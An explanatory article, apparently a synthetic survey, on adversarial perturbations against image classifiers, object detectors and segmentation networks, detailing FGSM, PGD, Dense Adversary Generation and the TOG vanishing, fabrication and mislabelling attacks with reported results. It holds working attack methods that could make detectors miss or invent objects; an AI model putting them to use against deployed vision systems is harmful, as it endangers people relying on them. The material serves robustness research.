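# Adversarial perturbations that corrupt every output label of object detectors and segmentation models

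## How one label is attacked, and what detectors and segmentation models output

An adversarial perturbation is a small change computed to make a model's output wrong when added to its input. In an image, the change is usually too faint for a person to notice. Researchers have studied such perturbations mostly on image classifiers, which give each picture a single label such as "panda" or "school bus". Object detectors and semantic segmentation models give many labels per picture. A detector draws a box around each object and names what is inside, while a segmentation model assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel. The attacks on both grew out of attacks on a single label.

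### Attacking a single label

A classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters θ. It takes an image x, which is a list of pixel values, and outputs one raw score, or logit, per class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. Training measures the model's error with a loss L(θ, x, y), where y is the correct label. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to y. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

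An attacker does the same calculation with the roles swapped. The parameters stay fixed, and the attacker computes ∇ₓL, the gradient with respect to the image: for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose. The pixels then move uphill. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

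x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount, ε. The budget is ε, the most any pixel value may change.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the large effect of such small changes to the number of inputs. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. If every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score moves by ε·m·n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with ε and m both at 0.01 the score shifts by about 15, which is very large for a logit. Random noise of the same size would typically shift it by only about 0.04, because the changes mostly cancel. They argue that deep networks, though not weighted sums, behave linearly enough for the same method to work. In the best-known demonstration, a step of 0.007, about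 the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can store, changed a network's label for a photograph from panda to gibbon. On small colour photographs with a budget of 0.1, the method caused errors on 87% of images, and the network gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

Papers state budgets in two units. Pixel values run from 0 to 255 in a stored image, and many papers rescale them to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8 on the first scale is about 0.031 on the second. A budget that caps the largest single change bounds the l-infinity norm of the perturbation. The common alternative is the l2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes. If a perturbation changes three pixel values by 2, −2 and 1, its l-infinity norm is 2 and its l2 norm is 3. Neither norm measures very well how visible a perturbation is, and some newer benchmarks add measures modelled on human perception.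 An l-infinity budget above 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale is meaningless because an attacker could turn any picture uniformly grey, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

One big step is only right if the loss keeps rising in a straight line over the whole budget. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, drops that assumption by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

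xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. Suppose a pixel starts at 100 with a budget of 8 and steps of 2. Four upward steps bring it to 108. A fifth would bring it to 110, and the projection puts it back at 108. If the gradient later changes sign, the pixel can move back down, which is impossible in a one-step attack.

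Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD finds nearly the worst perturbation. For each of five images from each of two datasets, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points inside the budget. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better, but conceded that rare, isolated, worse points might exist. PGD's extra steps do make it stronger than the one-step attack. On a network they had hardened by training on attacked images, accuracy on small photographs was 87.3% without an attack. At a budget of 8, it was 56.1% under the one-step attack and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

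So far the attacker wants any wrong label. That is an untargeted attack. In a targeted attack the attacker picks the wrong label, t, and lowers the loss for it. In the notation of *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the one-step version becomes

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t))

Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) note in *Adversarial Examples* that untargeted attacks are easier, since any wrong class will do. The literature on detection and segmentation also uses "target" for an item that the model labels, which is the whole image in classification, a candidate box in detection, and a pixel in segmentation. A targeted attack is still one with a chosen wrong label, however many targets it covers.

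These attacks are white-box: they need the model's gradient, and so full access to the model. An attacker without access can compute the perturbation on a different model, the surrogate, and try it on the target. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, call the property that makes this possible transferability. Transferred perturbations are usually weaker. Seven steps of PGD on the gradients of the hardened network of Mądry and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. When the same seven steps were computed on a separately trained copy, the network's accuracy was 64.2%. With a copy trained only on clean images, it was 86.0%, barely below the score without any attack. Ordinary networks are more vulnerable to each other's perturbations than this hardened one was, but white-box and transfer results generally differ, so a number from one setting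 should never be used in place of one from the other.

### What a detector outputs

A detector outputs a list in which each entry has a class, a confidence score, and four numbers that define a rectangle. Three detector designs produce such lists, and all three are still in use. In October 2026, the microscopy study *Label-free cell counting and viability prediction with brightfield imaging and deep learning* trained one of each on the same images to count cells.

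Two-stage detectors find candidate boxes and then classify them. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) gave this design its standard form. A convolutional network reduces a 1000 by 600 pixel image to a grid of about 60 by 40 positions. Each position has nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, for a total of roughly 20,000 anchors. For each anchor, a small network outputs a score for "object or not" and four corrections that move and stretch the anchor to fit the object. For instance, a horizontal correction of 0.25 moves the centre of a 128-pixel-wide anchor 32 pixels to the right. This fitting step is called box regression, and the resulting boxes are called proposals.

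Many proposals surround the same object, so the next step removes duplicates. It uses intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two 10 by 10 boxes, one shifted 5 pixels sideways, share 50 square pixels and cover 150, so their IoU is 1/3. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats with the remaining boxes. With a threshold of 0.7, Ren and colleagues kept about 2,000 proposals per image, and at test time they passed only the best 300 to the second stage. There a classifier computes logits for each proposal, one per object class and one for "background", and box regression adjusts the rectangle again. A last round of NMS removes duplicates from the final list.

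One-stage detectors skip the proposals. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first YOLO model, which divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid and outputs two boxes per cell, 98 in all. Each box has a confidence that it holds an object and fits it well, and each cell has a probability for each of 20 classes. The final score is the product of the two, so a box with confidence 0.6 in a cell with probability 0.9 for "dog" scores 0.54 as a dog. An attacker can therefore suppress a detection by lowering either number. NMS added only 2 to 3 points of accuracy in that first model, but later versions output far more boxes. Ultralytics, the company behind recent versions, says its YOLOv8 and YOLO11 models output thousands of overlapping raw predictions per image.

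*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced the third design, the detection transformer, with a model called DETR. DETR always outputs the same number of predictions, or slots, and that number is well above the number of objects in a typical image. Images in COCO, the standard collection of everyday photographs for this task, contain seven objects on average, so most slots must be assigned a special "no object" class. During training, an algorithm matches each real object to exactly one slot and penalises the other slots for claiming it. This training and the attention layers, which let each slot's computation draw on every other slot and on the whole image, keep duplicates down, so DETR needs no NMS.

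Newer detectors combine features of these designs. The current YOLO26 has one output branch that needs NMS and another, trained on one-to-one pairs, that does not (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *Ultralytics YOLO26*). Skipping NMS lowers the COCO score by less than a point. Ultralytics reports scores of 40.9 to 57.5 across the five model sizes with NMS and 40.1 to 56.9 without it. Attacks that work by overloading the NMS step have nothing to overload when the model skips it.

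A detector can give an object the wrong label, miss an object, report one that does not exist, or put a box in the wrong place. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, sort attacks largely by these errors and add a mixed category for attacks that simply make the output differ from the truth. Misplacement is often overlooked, but Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, cite an attack that only shifts boxes. Some of these errors are closely related inside the model. In a two-stage detector, a missing object is often one that the model has wrongly labelled "background".

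### What a segmentation model outputs

The classic segmentation network computes a low-resolution map of class scores, then upsamples it until every pixel has its own set of logits. Each pixel gets the class with the highest logit. Pascal VOC, a benchmark that early papers used for both detection and segmentation, has 20 object classes plus background, and its images measure about 500 by 375 pixels. One image therefore produces 187,500 labels and nearly four million logits. Newer models such as Mask2Former output a set of masks, each with a class, instead of classifying each pixel separately. Neither kind of model uses boxes or NMS, and the only possible error at a pixel is a wrong class.

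### How papers score the damage

The standard score for detection is mean average precision (mAP). To compute it for one class, such as dogs, all the boxes that the detector labelled "dog" in the test images are sorted by confidence. A box counts as correct if its IoU with a real dog reaches a threshold, often 0.5, and no higher-ranked box has already matched that dog. For example, there might be two real dogs and three boxes, of which only the first and third are correct. Precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, is 1 when the first dog is found and 2/3 when the second is found. The average precision for dogs is the mean of those two values, about 0.83. If cats score 0.5, the mAP over both classes is about 0.67, which papers usually print as 67. Benchmarks differ in how they smooth the precision values, and COCO also averages over several IoU thresholds, so a poorly fitting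 box earns less credit even with the right label. Scores on Pascal VOC and COCO are therefore not comparable.

If a perturbation relabels both correctly detected dogs in the example as cats, the only "dog" box left is the false one, and the average precision for dogs is zero. It is also zero if the perturbation leaves both labels right but shifts the boxes until their IoU with the dogs is 0.4. A fall in mAP therefore doesn't distinguish wrong labels from misplaced boxes.

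Segmentation papers report mean IoU, or mIoU, which applies the same overlap measure to regions of pixels. For example, an image might have ten pixels, four of cat and six of background. The model labels three cat pixels correctly, calls the fourth background, and calls one background pixel cat. The predicted and true cat regions share three pixels and together cover five, so the IoU for cat is 0.6. The background regions share five and cover seven, so the IoU for background is about 0.71. The mIoU is the average of the two, about 0.66, although 80% of the pixels are right. If an attack turns the whole image into background, 60% of the pixels are still right, but the IoU is 0 for cat and 0.6 for background, so the mIoU drops to 0.3. It reaches zero only when every pixel is mislabeled.

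### One image, many labels

An attack on a classifier must make the label of x + δ, the image plus the perturbation, differ from the correct label y. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the attack Dense Adversary Generation, extends this goal to detection and segmentation. A single δ must make the highest logit at every target tₙ, with n running from 1 to N, belong to a class other than the correct one. N is 1 in classification, the number of proposals in detection (hundreds or thousands), and the number of pixels in segmentation.

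The conditions can conflict. Raising a pixel value may push one target towards a wrong label and its neighbour more firmly into the right one. Goodfellow and colleagues had already found a smaller version of this problem in classifiers with several classes, where usually no single perturbation lines up with the weights of all the classes. The number of pixel values per label makes the problem look worse. An attacker can change 150,528 pixel values to corrupt the one label a classifier gives a 224 by 224 image, but has only three per label when attacking a segmentation network on a Pascal VOC image.

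That ratio overstates the difficulty, because each pixel value affects many labels. In the larger of the two networks that Ren and colleagues tested, each grid position draws on a window 228 pixels wide, and the grid positions are 16 pixels apart. A single pixel therefore feeds into about 200 positions and some 1,800 anchors. Neighbouring windows overlap almost completely, so their gradients can often agree, particularly inside one object. Whether a dense attack works depends on how far that agreement outweighs the conflicts between gradients, which cannot be determined from these counts alone.

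Detectors are also harder to attack because several proposals can cover the same object. If ten proposals cover a dog and the attack mislabels nine, the tenth can still give a correct detection alongside the wrong ones. An attack can also succeed on only part of an image, for example by changing the labels of 90% of its pixels, so papers report results as drops in mAP and mIoU.

The attacks covered here change a trained model's input, not its parameters or training data. They spread a small perturbation of bounded size over the whole image. Patch attacks, a separate line of work, change only one area, for example with a printed sticker, and are usually easy to see.

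## Dense Adversary Generation, the 2017 attack on every target at once

Segmentation networks finish by classifying each pixel separately, and two-stage detectors do the same for each proposal. Xie and colleagues used this similarity to design Dense Adversary Generation, or DAG. An attack on a classifier lowers the score of the correct label relative to a wrong one. DAG adds up this difference in scores over every target in the image, whether a pixel or a proposal, and lowers the sum. Two other groups were attacking segmentation networks on street scenes at about the same time, but Xie and colleagues also attacked detectors with the same algorithm. They tested it on 736 images for segmentation and 4,952 for detection.

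### Choosing the wrong labels

The attacker starts with a trained model, an image x, and a list of targets t₁ to t_N, each with a correct label yₙ.

Each target also needs a wrong label, wₙ, for the attack to push it towards. For each image, Xie and colleagues draw one random permutation of the classes that maps every class to a different one, and use it to choose the wrong label for every target in that image. If the permutation maps dog to train and person to sofa, the attack pushes every dog pixel towards train and every person pixel towards sofa. This probably reduces conflicts between neighbouring targets, because with a separate draw for each pixel, the attack might push one dog pixel towards train and the one beside it towards cow.

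The permutation includes background. With Pascal VOC's 20 object classes, a given class has a 1 in 20 chance of being mapped to background, in which case a successful attack removes the object from the output instead of labeling it as another class.

### The loss, the active set and the step

Call the correct label's lead over the assigned wrong label the margin. If z(x, t, c) is the logit that the model gives class c at target t, the margin of target n is

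mₙ(x) = z(x, tₙ, yₙ) − z(x, tₙ, wₙ)

The attacker lowers a loss equal to the sum of the margins over all N targets. That sum alone is a poor guide because it can be negative while the model still labels some targets correctly. If one target has a margin of −10 and another has a margin of 3, the total is −7, but the model still labels the second target correctly. The attack could keep lowering the total indefinitely by reducing the margin of the first target, which is already mislabeled.

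DAG prevents this by dropping targets it has already corrupted. At every step the model classifies all N targets again, and the sum includes only those whose highest logit still belongs to the correct class, which Xie and colleagues call the active target set. If a later step makes a corrupted target correct again, that target rejoins the set. The set usually shrinks quickly, which also reduces the computation in later steps.

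Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, write the same idea as a loss of max(0, margin) for each pixel, so a pixel with a negative margin contributes no gradient. They measure the margin against the highest-scoring wrong class, whereas Xie and colleagues use the class that the permutation assigned.

Every active target has the same weight in DAG's sum, because the loss uses raw logits. Cross-entropy would instead weight each target by 1 − p, the size of its gradient with respect to the correct class's logit, where p is the probability that the model gives that class. A pixel that the model labels correctly with p = 0.99 would get a weight of 0.01, and a pixel already mislabelled, with p = 0.05, would get 0.95. An attack that raised cross-entropy over the whole image would therefore put most of its weight on pixels it had already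 corrupted. Rony and colleagues' measurements fit this account. On one modern segmentation network, PGD with cross-entropy needed a median perturbation of about 80/255 to mislabel 99% of the pixels, while DAG needed less than 6/255. Later attacks refine the weighting.

Each step follows the summed gradient of the active targets:

g = Σ over active targets of [ ∇ₓ z(x, tₙ, wₙ) − ∇ₓ z(x, tₙ, yₙ) ]

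x ← x + γ · g / ‖g‖∞

The first term raises the wrong logits and the second lowers the correct ones. Each step divides g by ‖g‖∞, its largest absolute entry, and multiplies it by γ = 0.5, so the most affected pixel value moves by exactly half a level on the 0-to-255 scale and the others move by less. The attack stops when the active set is empty, or after 200 steps for segmentation and 150 for detection. The perturbation is the sum of the steps, and a final operation clips pixel values to the range 0 to 255.

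The stopping rule in the released code is looser than the one in the paper. According to Rony and colleagues, the code stops once 99% of the pixels are mislabeled, because on large images the attack rarely mislabels all of them, even after hundreds of steps. An image from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, measures 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, so the attack can stop with about 21,000 pixels still correct.

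In their reviews, Wiyatno and colleagues list DAG as a targeted attack because every target has an assigned wrong label, while Yuan and colleagues call it non-targeted. Each description fits part of the algorithm. DAG pushes each target towards its assigned label, but removes it from the active set as soon as any wrong label scores highest. For example, if DAG pushes a dog pixel towards train and the pixel is classified as cow instead, DAG treats it as finished.

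An attacker who wants particular wrong labels can replace the permutation with a map of chosen labels. The code on GitHub has options for making a segmentation network output a circle, a diamond or a strip. In their conference slides, Xie and colleagues show one perturbation that makes two networks draw two different shapes, both labelled as a bus. They also produced what they call a fooling image, in which a network finds objects but a person cannot recognise anything. These are selected examples without success rates, so they show that such control is possible but not how often it works.

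### DAG with a single target

A classifier's only target is the whole image, so the sum has one term and the active set contains the image until its label changes. DAG then becomes an ordinary iterative attack that steps along the gradient that raises the wrong logit and lowers the correct one, recomputes the gradient after each step, and stops at the first wrong label.

Unlike PGD, DAG has no projection, so nothing pulls a pixel back once it has moved far from its original value. DAG also changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient, whereas PGD changes every pixel by the same amount. Suppose the gradient for three pixel values is (4, 2, −1). A PGD sign step of 0.5 moves them by (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) and gains 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.5 on a linear model. DAG moves them by (0.5, 0.25, −0.125) and gains about 2.6. The sign step gains more for the same largest change, but DAG's step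 gains more per unit of l2 norm, because its norm is 0.57 against 0.87. DAG therefore tends to make perturbations that are small on average and have a few high peaks.

### Three targets and two pixels

A toy model with three targets makes the role of the active set visible. Suppose an image has only two pixel values, a and b, which both start at 0 and may go negative. The model has two classes, so the permutation can only swap them, and the wrong label for each target is simply the other class. The three margins are

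m₁ = 0.9 + a

m₂ = 0.6 + b

m₃ = 0.3 + a − 0.5b

All three margins are positive at the start, so the model labels every target correctly. Their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −0.5). The second and third conflict in b, because lowering b reduces target 2's margin but increases target 3's.

At the first step, all three targets are active and their gradients add up to (2, 0.5). The attack moves in the opposite direction, (−2, −0.5). It divides this vector by its largest absolute value, 2, and multiplies by 0.5 to get a step of (−0.5, −0.125), which flips target 3. The remaining two gradients add up to (1, 1), so the second step is (−0.5, −0.5), which flips the other two targets.

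| | Pixel values (a, b) | Margin 1 | Margin 2 | Margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| After step 1 | (−0.5, −0.125) | 0.4 | 0.475 | −0.1375 |
| After step 2 | (−1, −0.625) | −0.1 | −0.025 | −0.3875 |

Attacking one target at a time fails here. Two steps of (−0.5, 0) against target 1 alone lower its margin to −0.1 and also flip target 3, but the margin of target 2 stays at 0.6 because it does not depend on a. Two steps of (0, −0.5) against target 2 alone flip it but raise the margin of target 3 from 0.3 to 0.8.

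Removing the active set, which keeps all three gradients in the sum at every step, also makes the attack less efficient. The second step is then another (−0.5, −0.125), which leaves the margins at −0.1, 0.35 and −0.575. Their total is negative although target 2 is still correct. The attack needs five steps to flip target 2, and by then it has moved a by 2.5 instead of 1. Most of that movement is wasted on targets that were already wrong.

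Real networks are nonlinear and have thousands of targets, so the toy example cannot be used to predict how often a single perturbation that fools every target exists. It does show why summing over targets should be combined with dropping those already misclassified.

### Proposals that change under attack

In segmentation the targets are pixels, and their positions stay the same when the image is attacked. A two-stage detector computes its proposals from the image, so the attack changes the proposals. The perturbation was computed only to corrupt the old proposals, and Xie and colleagues found that the network may still classify the new ones correctly.

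Attacking every possible box would solve the problem, but a typical Pascal VOC image contains nearly nine billion rectangles with whole-pixel corners, far too many to attack. Xie and colleagues instead made the proposals much denser. In the NMS step that thins out the proposals, they raised the IoU threshold from 0.70 to 0.90, which increased the average number kept from about 300 to about 3,000 per image.

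At a higher threshold, NMS deletes a box only if it almost coincides with a higher-scoring one. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted sideways by d pixels, have an IoU of (100 − d)/(100 + d). At a threshold of 0.70, the lower-scoring box survives only if d is at least 18. At 0.90, a shift of 6 pixels is enough. A new proposal on the attacked image is therefore likely to lie within a few pixels of one that the attack has already corrupted. The two boxes contain nearly the same picture, so Xie and colleagues expected the error to carry over to the new one.

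They then discarded most of the boxes on empty background. A proposal stayed on the list if its IoU with the nearest real object was above 0.1 and the network gave that object's class a confidence above 0.1. The overlap condition is loose enough that a 100-pixel-wide box shifted sideways by 81 pixels still meets it, so the attack covers poorly placed boxes as well as good ones.

To check the remedy, Xie and colleagues varied the NMS threshold between 0.60 and 0.90 and attacked two versions of Faster R-CNN with perturbations computed on one of them. Raising the threshold lowered the mAP after the attack. It also slowed convergence, because the attack had more targets to corrupt. The experiment supports the explanation but doesn't guarantee that every box will be mislabeled, because DAG ensures wrong labels only on the boxes in its list and relies on errors spreading to nearby boxes.

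The white-box attacker can make this change freely, because it affects only the attacker's own computation and the detector under attack keeps its normal settings. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, nevertheless treat the dependence on proposals as a serious restriction and conclude that DAG applies directly only to two-stage detectors. That is true of the procedure as published, but the loss needs only a list of things that the model classifies. A one-stage detector has such a list in its fixed anchors, which do not move when the image changes. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, ran DAG against the one-stage detector SSD as one of several tests for a defence, and it reduced the undefended model's mAP from 78.7 to 0.0. They ran 100 steps under an l2 budget of 3.0, which on a 300 by 300 image allows an average change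 of about 1.5 levels per colour value, several times what DAG used in 2017.

### What the attack did to eight networks

Xie and colleagues attacked four segmentation networks and four detectors, with full access to each model. The segmentation networks use the classic upsampling design known as FCN, and the detectors are all Faster R-CNN. All eight build on an older image classifier, either AlexNet, ZFNet or the 16-layer VGG. Each group of four consists of two networks, each in two versions, one with a larger training set. Segmentation scores are mIoU and detection scores are mAP, both in percent on Pascal VOC.

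| Network | Clean images | After shuffled perturbation | After DAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, AlexNet | 48.04 | 48.04 | 3.98 |
| FCN, AlexNet, more data | 48.92 | 48.91 | 3.98 |
| FCN, VGG | 65.49 | 65.47 | 4.09 |
| FCN, VGG, more data | 67.09 | 67.08 | 4.18 |
| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet | 58.70 | 58.33 | 3.61 |
| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet, more data | 61.07 | 60.94 | 1.95 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG | 69.14 | 68.68 | 5.92 |
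| Faster R-CNN, VGG, more data | 72.07 | 71.97 | 3.36 |

Every network lost at least 90% of its score. Other groups have reproduced the result. Wei, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*, ran DAG on their own Faster R-CNN and reduced its mAP from 70 to 5. Chow and colleagues measured a fall from 67.37 to 3.56 on another Faster R-CNN.

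The column for shuffled perturbations is a control that tests whether a perturbation lowers the score merely by adding noise. Xie and colleagues randomly shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation, added it to the image again, and averaged the results over three shuffles. Shuffling destroys the pattern but keeps the same values, so the l-infinity and l2 norms don't change. The shuffled perturbations lowered the score by at most 0.46 points, so the damage comes from the arrangement of the changes and not from their size.

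A DAG perturbation can lose most of its effect when the image is resized. Chow and colleagues computed DAG perturbations for images of 600 by 600 pixels and then resized the attacked images to 400 by 400. The same detector's mAP rose from below 3 to 59.82, within about eight points of its clean score. Xie and colleagues tested the perturbations on other networks and found that they worked mainly on those with the same architecture.

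The 2017 paper reports that detectors trained on more data were often more sensitive to the attack. In both pairs of detectors in the table, the version trained on more data scores higher before the attack and lower after it, but two pairs are weak evidence for a general rule. The segmentation networks do not show this pattern, since their scores after the attack are almost the same with either training set.

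### What four points of mIoU mean

The segmentation scores all end close to 4, probably because Xie and colleagues excluded pixels whose correct label is background from the loss, a simplification they mention in a footnote.

A mean IoU of 4.09% over 21 classes corresponds to class scores that add up to about 86%. If the attack had reduced all 20 object classes to zero, a background IoU of 86% would account for the whole total. The same calculation gives 84% to 88% for the other three segmentation networks. Most likely, the attacked networks mislabelled almost every object pixel but still labelled most of the background correctly.

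In these experiments, "every target" means every target on an object. Background is the most common class in Pascal VOC, so a large share of the pixel labels stayed correct. This makes little difference to someone who relies on the network to find objects, but it matters when comparing DAG's 2017 numbers with later work. Rony and colleagues, for example, count an attack as successful only if 99% of all labelled pixels are wrong, including background. That task is harder and can need a larger perturbation.

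Detection mAP has no background class, so a box that the attack leaves unchanged can raise the score only if it finds an object. The mAP figures therefore have no similar floor.

### How many steps, and how large a change

Although the limits are 200 and 150 steps, most images need far fewer. The attack took an average of 31.78 steps on the AlexNet segmentation network and 54.02 on the VGG one, and 47.05 on the ZFNet detector and 41.42 on the VGG one. Fewer than 1% of the images still had active targets at the limit, and even on those the perturbation did considerable damage.

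Xie and colleagues conclude that detectors are generally harder to attack than segmentation networks, and suggest that this is because an image has many more possible boxes than pixels. Their average step counts only partly support the conclusion. The ZFNet detector took more steps to attack than the AlexNet segmentation network, but the VGG detector took fewer than the VGG segmentation network, and only the VGG pair is built on the same classifier. The explanation is also doubtful, because DAG attacks at most about 3,000 boxes per image, far fewer than the pixels in a typical segmentation image.

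Running time depends mostly on the number of steps. Wei and colleagues needed 9.3 seconds per image, and Chow and colleagues needed about 8. That is fast enough for an attacker who prepares a few images in advance, but far too slow for live video.

Xie and colleagues measured how visible the perturbations are by summing the squared changes over each pixel's three colours, averaging over all pixels and taking the square root. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the results lie between 0.0025 and 0.0030 for segmentation and between 0.0015 and 0.0027 for detection. That is about 0.4 to 0.8 on a scale of 0 to 255, so the typical change is less than one level. In the paper's opening example, the attacked segmentation network labels a photograph of a dog as train and person, although no colour value changes by as much as 10 levels.

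This kind of average can hide large local changes. If one pixel in a hundred changes by 8 levels in a single colour and the rest stay the same, the measure is 0.8. Chow and colleagues report other measures for their run on Faster R-CNN. The largest change was about 6 levels, roughly half the pixels were unchanged, and the attacked images scored 0.999 on structural similarity, a measure modelled on human vision that is 1 for identical images.

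DAG has no perturbation budget, so all these numbers were measured after the attack. It keeps adding steps until it succeeds or reaches its step limit. *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) calls the method unbounded for this reason, although the step limit caps the change at a very generous 100 levels for segmentation and 75 for detection. Images that are hard to attack get larger perturbations. In Wei and colleagues' examples, DAG needed one step for a picture of a cat, and the change was imperceptible. A picture of a motorbike took 81 steps, and they describe its perturbation as very obvious.

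For this reason, a low score after DAG is a poor measure of a model's robustness. A network that fails under a change of 2 levels and one that fails only at 20 can both end near zero. The size of the perturbation when the attack succeeds is more informative, and DAG's perturbations are larger than necessary because it accumulates gradients and never tries to shrink what it has added. Rony and colleagues compared DAG with their own attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation. On four combinations of model and dataset, DAG's median l-infinity norm was between 5 and 9 levels, while their attack succeeded with 0.24 to 0.51 levels, at least sixteen times less. Judging these models by DAG alone would greatly overestimate their robustness.

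The step size also affects DAG's results. Rony and colleagues ran DAG with steps of 0.003 and 0.001 on the 0-to-1 scale, on either side of the original setting of about 0.002. With the smaller step, DAG found smaller perturbations for some images but did not succeed on others within 500 iterations. Both versions are still used as baselines, for instance in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024).

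DAG produces fractional pixel values, but ordinary image files store whole numbers. The average change in the 2017 experiments, taken over the three colours, was between about 0.2 and 0.45 levels, so rounding to the nearest level would erase many of the changes. Rony and colleagues point out that none of the attacks they tested, including DAG, produces a valid 8-bit image. An attacker who has to save the image before the model sees it may do less damage than the table suggests.

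The networks in the table, which include AlexNet and ZFNet, were already ageing in 2017, but DAG also works on newer segmentation models. Rony and colleagues tested it on DeepLabV3+, a much stronger convolutional network, and on SegFormer, which uses attention layers. With the larger step, it mislabelled 99% of the pixels in their test images. On DeepLabV3+ with street scenes, a perturbation of at most 8 levels was enough for about three quarters of the images, and at most 24 levels for nearly all of them.

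## Attacks on a detector's boxes, object scores and labels together

Dense Adversary Generation follows the gradient of the class scores alone, so it can leave a detector's boxes and object scores almost intact. If the attack relabels every car as a bus, a braking system that reacts to any large obstacle will still brake.

Winter and colleagues measured this difference with two scores. The first is average precision with all classes merged, which counts a well-placed box as correct whatever its label. The second is the share of real objects that the detector both finds and labels correctly. A mislabelling attack called EBAD cut YOLOv3's first score by only 19.5%, but its second by 51.0%.

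An attacker who wants to corrupt a detector's boxes and object scores as well as its labels needs a loss that covers all three, such as the loss developers used to train the detector.

### TOG: the training loss in reverse

Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, built a family of attacks on that loss and named it after "targeted adversarial objectness gradient". For YOLOv3 the loss has four terms:

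L = L_obj + λ₁ · L_noobj + λ₂ · L_loc + L_class

In training, a few candidate boxes are responsible for a real object. L_obj is small when these boxes have a confidence near 1, and L_noobj is small when all the others have a confidence near 0. L_loc adds up squared errors in the position and size of the responsible boxes, and L_class is the cross-entropy of their class probabilities. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed.

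The attack is PGD with one extra choice. The attacker writes a list of objects, O*, and computes the loss as if that list were the truth:

x′ ← Π( x′ ± α · sign(∇L(x′, O*)) )

Each step brings the detector's output closer to the list if the sign is minus and drives it away if the sign is plus. Chow and colleagues use ten steps of about 2 levels each, within a budget of 8 levels.

The untargeted form uses the list of correct objects and a plus sign, so it raises all the loss terms at once without targeting a particular error.

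The vanishing form uses an empty list of objects, so no box is responsible for an object and only L_noobj remains. The minus sign makes every step reduce this loss, which lowers the confidence of the boxes. A car whose confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.2 falls below the common cut-off of 0.25 and disappears from the output, although its class probability has not changed.

Fabrication keeps the empty list but uses a plus sign, which raises the confidence of boxes all over the image. Chow and colleagues used this version in their second 2020 paper, which also reran DAG. Their first paper instead raised the whole loss against the detector's own detections on the clean image, which also lowers its confidence in the objects it had found. On YOLOv3 with Pascal VOC images, the first paper's version reduced mAP to 1.41 and the second paper's reduced it to 0.25.

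For mislabelling, the list keeps every detected box and changes only the labels, and the sign is minus. The location and confidence terms keep the boxes in place while the class term changes their labels. For each object, the attacker can choose the second most likely class, which is usually the easiest to reach, or the least likely one.

Chow and colleagues ran all of these with full access to each detector. The scores below are mAP in percent.

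| Detector and dataset | Clean | Untargeted | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling, second most likely class | Mislabelling, least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, VOC | 83.43 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 3.15 | 2.80 |
| SSD300, VOC | 76.11 | 0.86 | 5.54 | 0.57 | 2.53 | 1.44 |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 67.37 | 2.64 | 0.14 | 1.24 | 2.14 | 1.44 |
| YOLOv3, COCO | 54.16 | 3.52 | 0.41 | 1.46 | 5.43 | 0.76 |

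The scores in each row are similar, but the attacks produce very different outputs. Vanishing leaves few or no boxes, fabrication produces far more boxes than the clean image does, and mislabelling produces about the same number with wrong labels. Fabrication can ruin the score even if the detector still finds the real objects. If 49 false "dog" boxes rank above the correct box for the only real dog, precision at that box is 1/50, so the average precision for dogs is 0.02.

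When Chow and colleagues targeted the least likely class, almost every object received a wrong label, but fewer than 80% received the targeted one.

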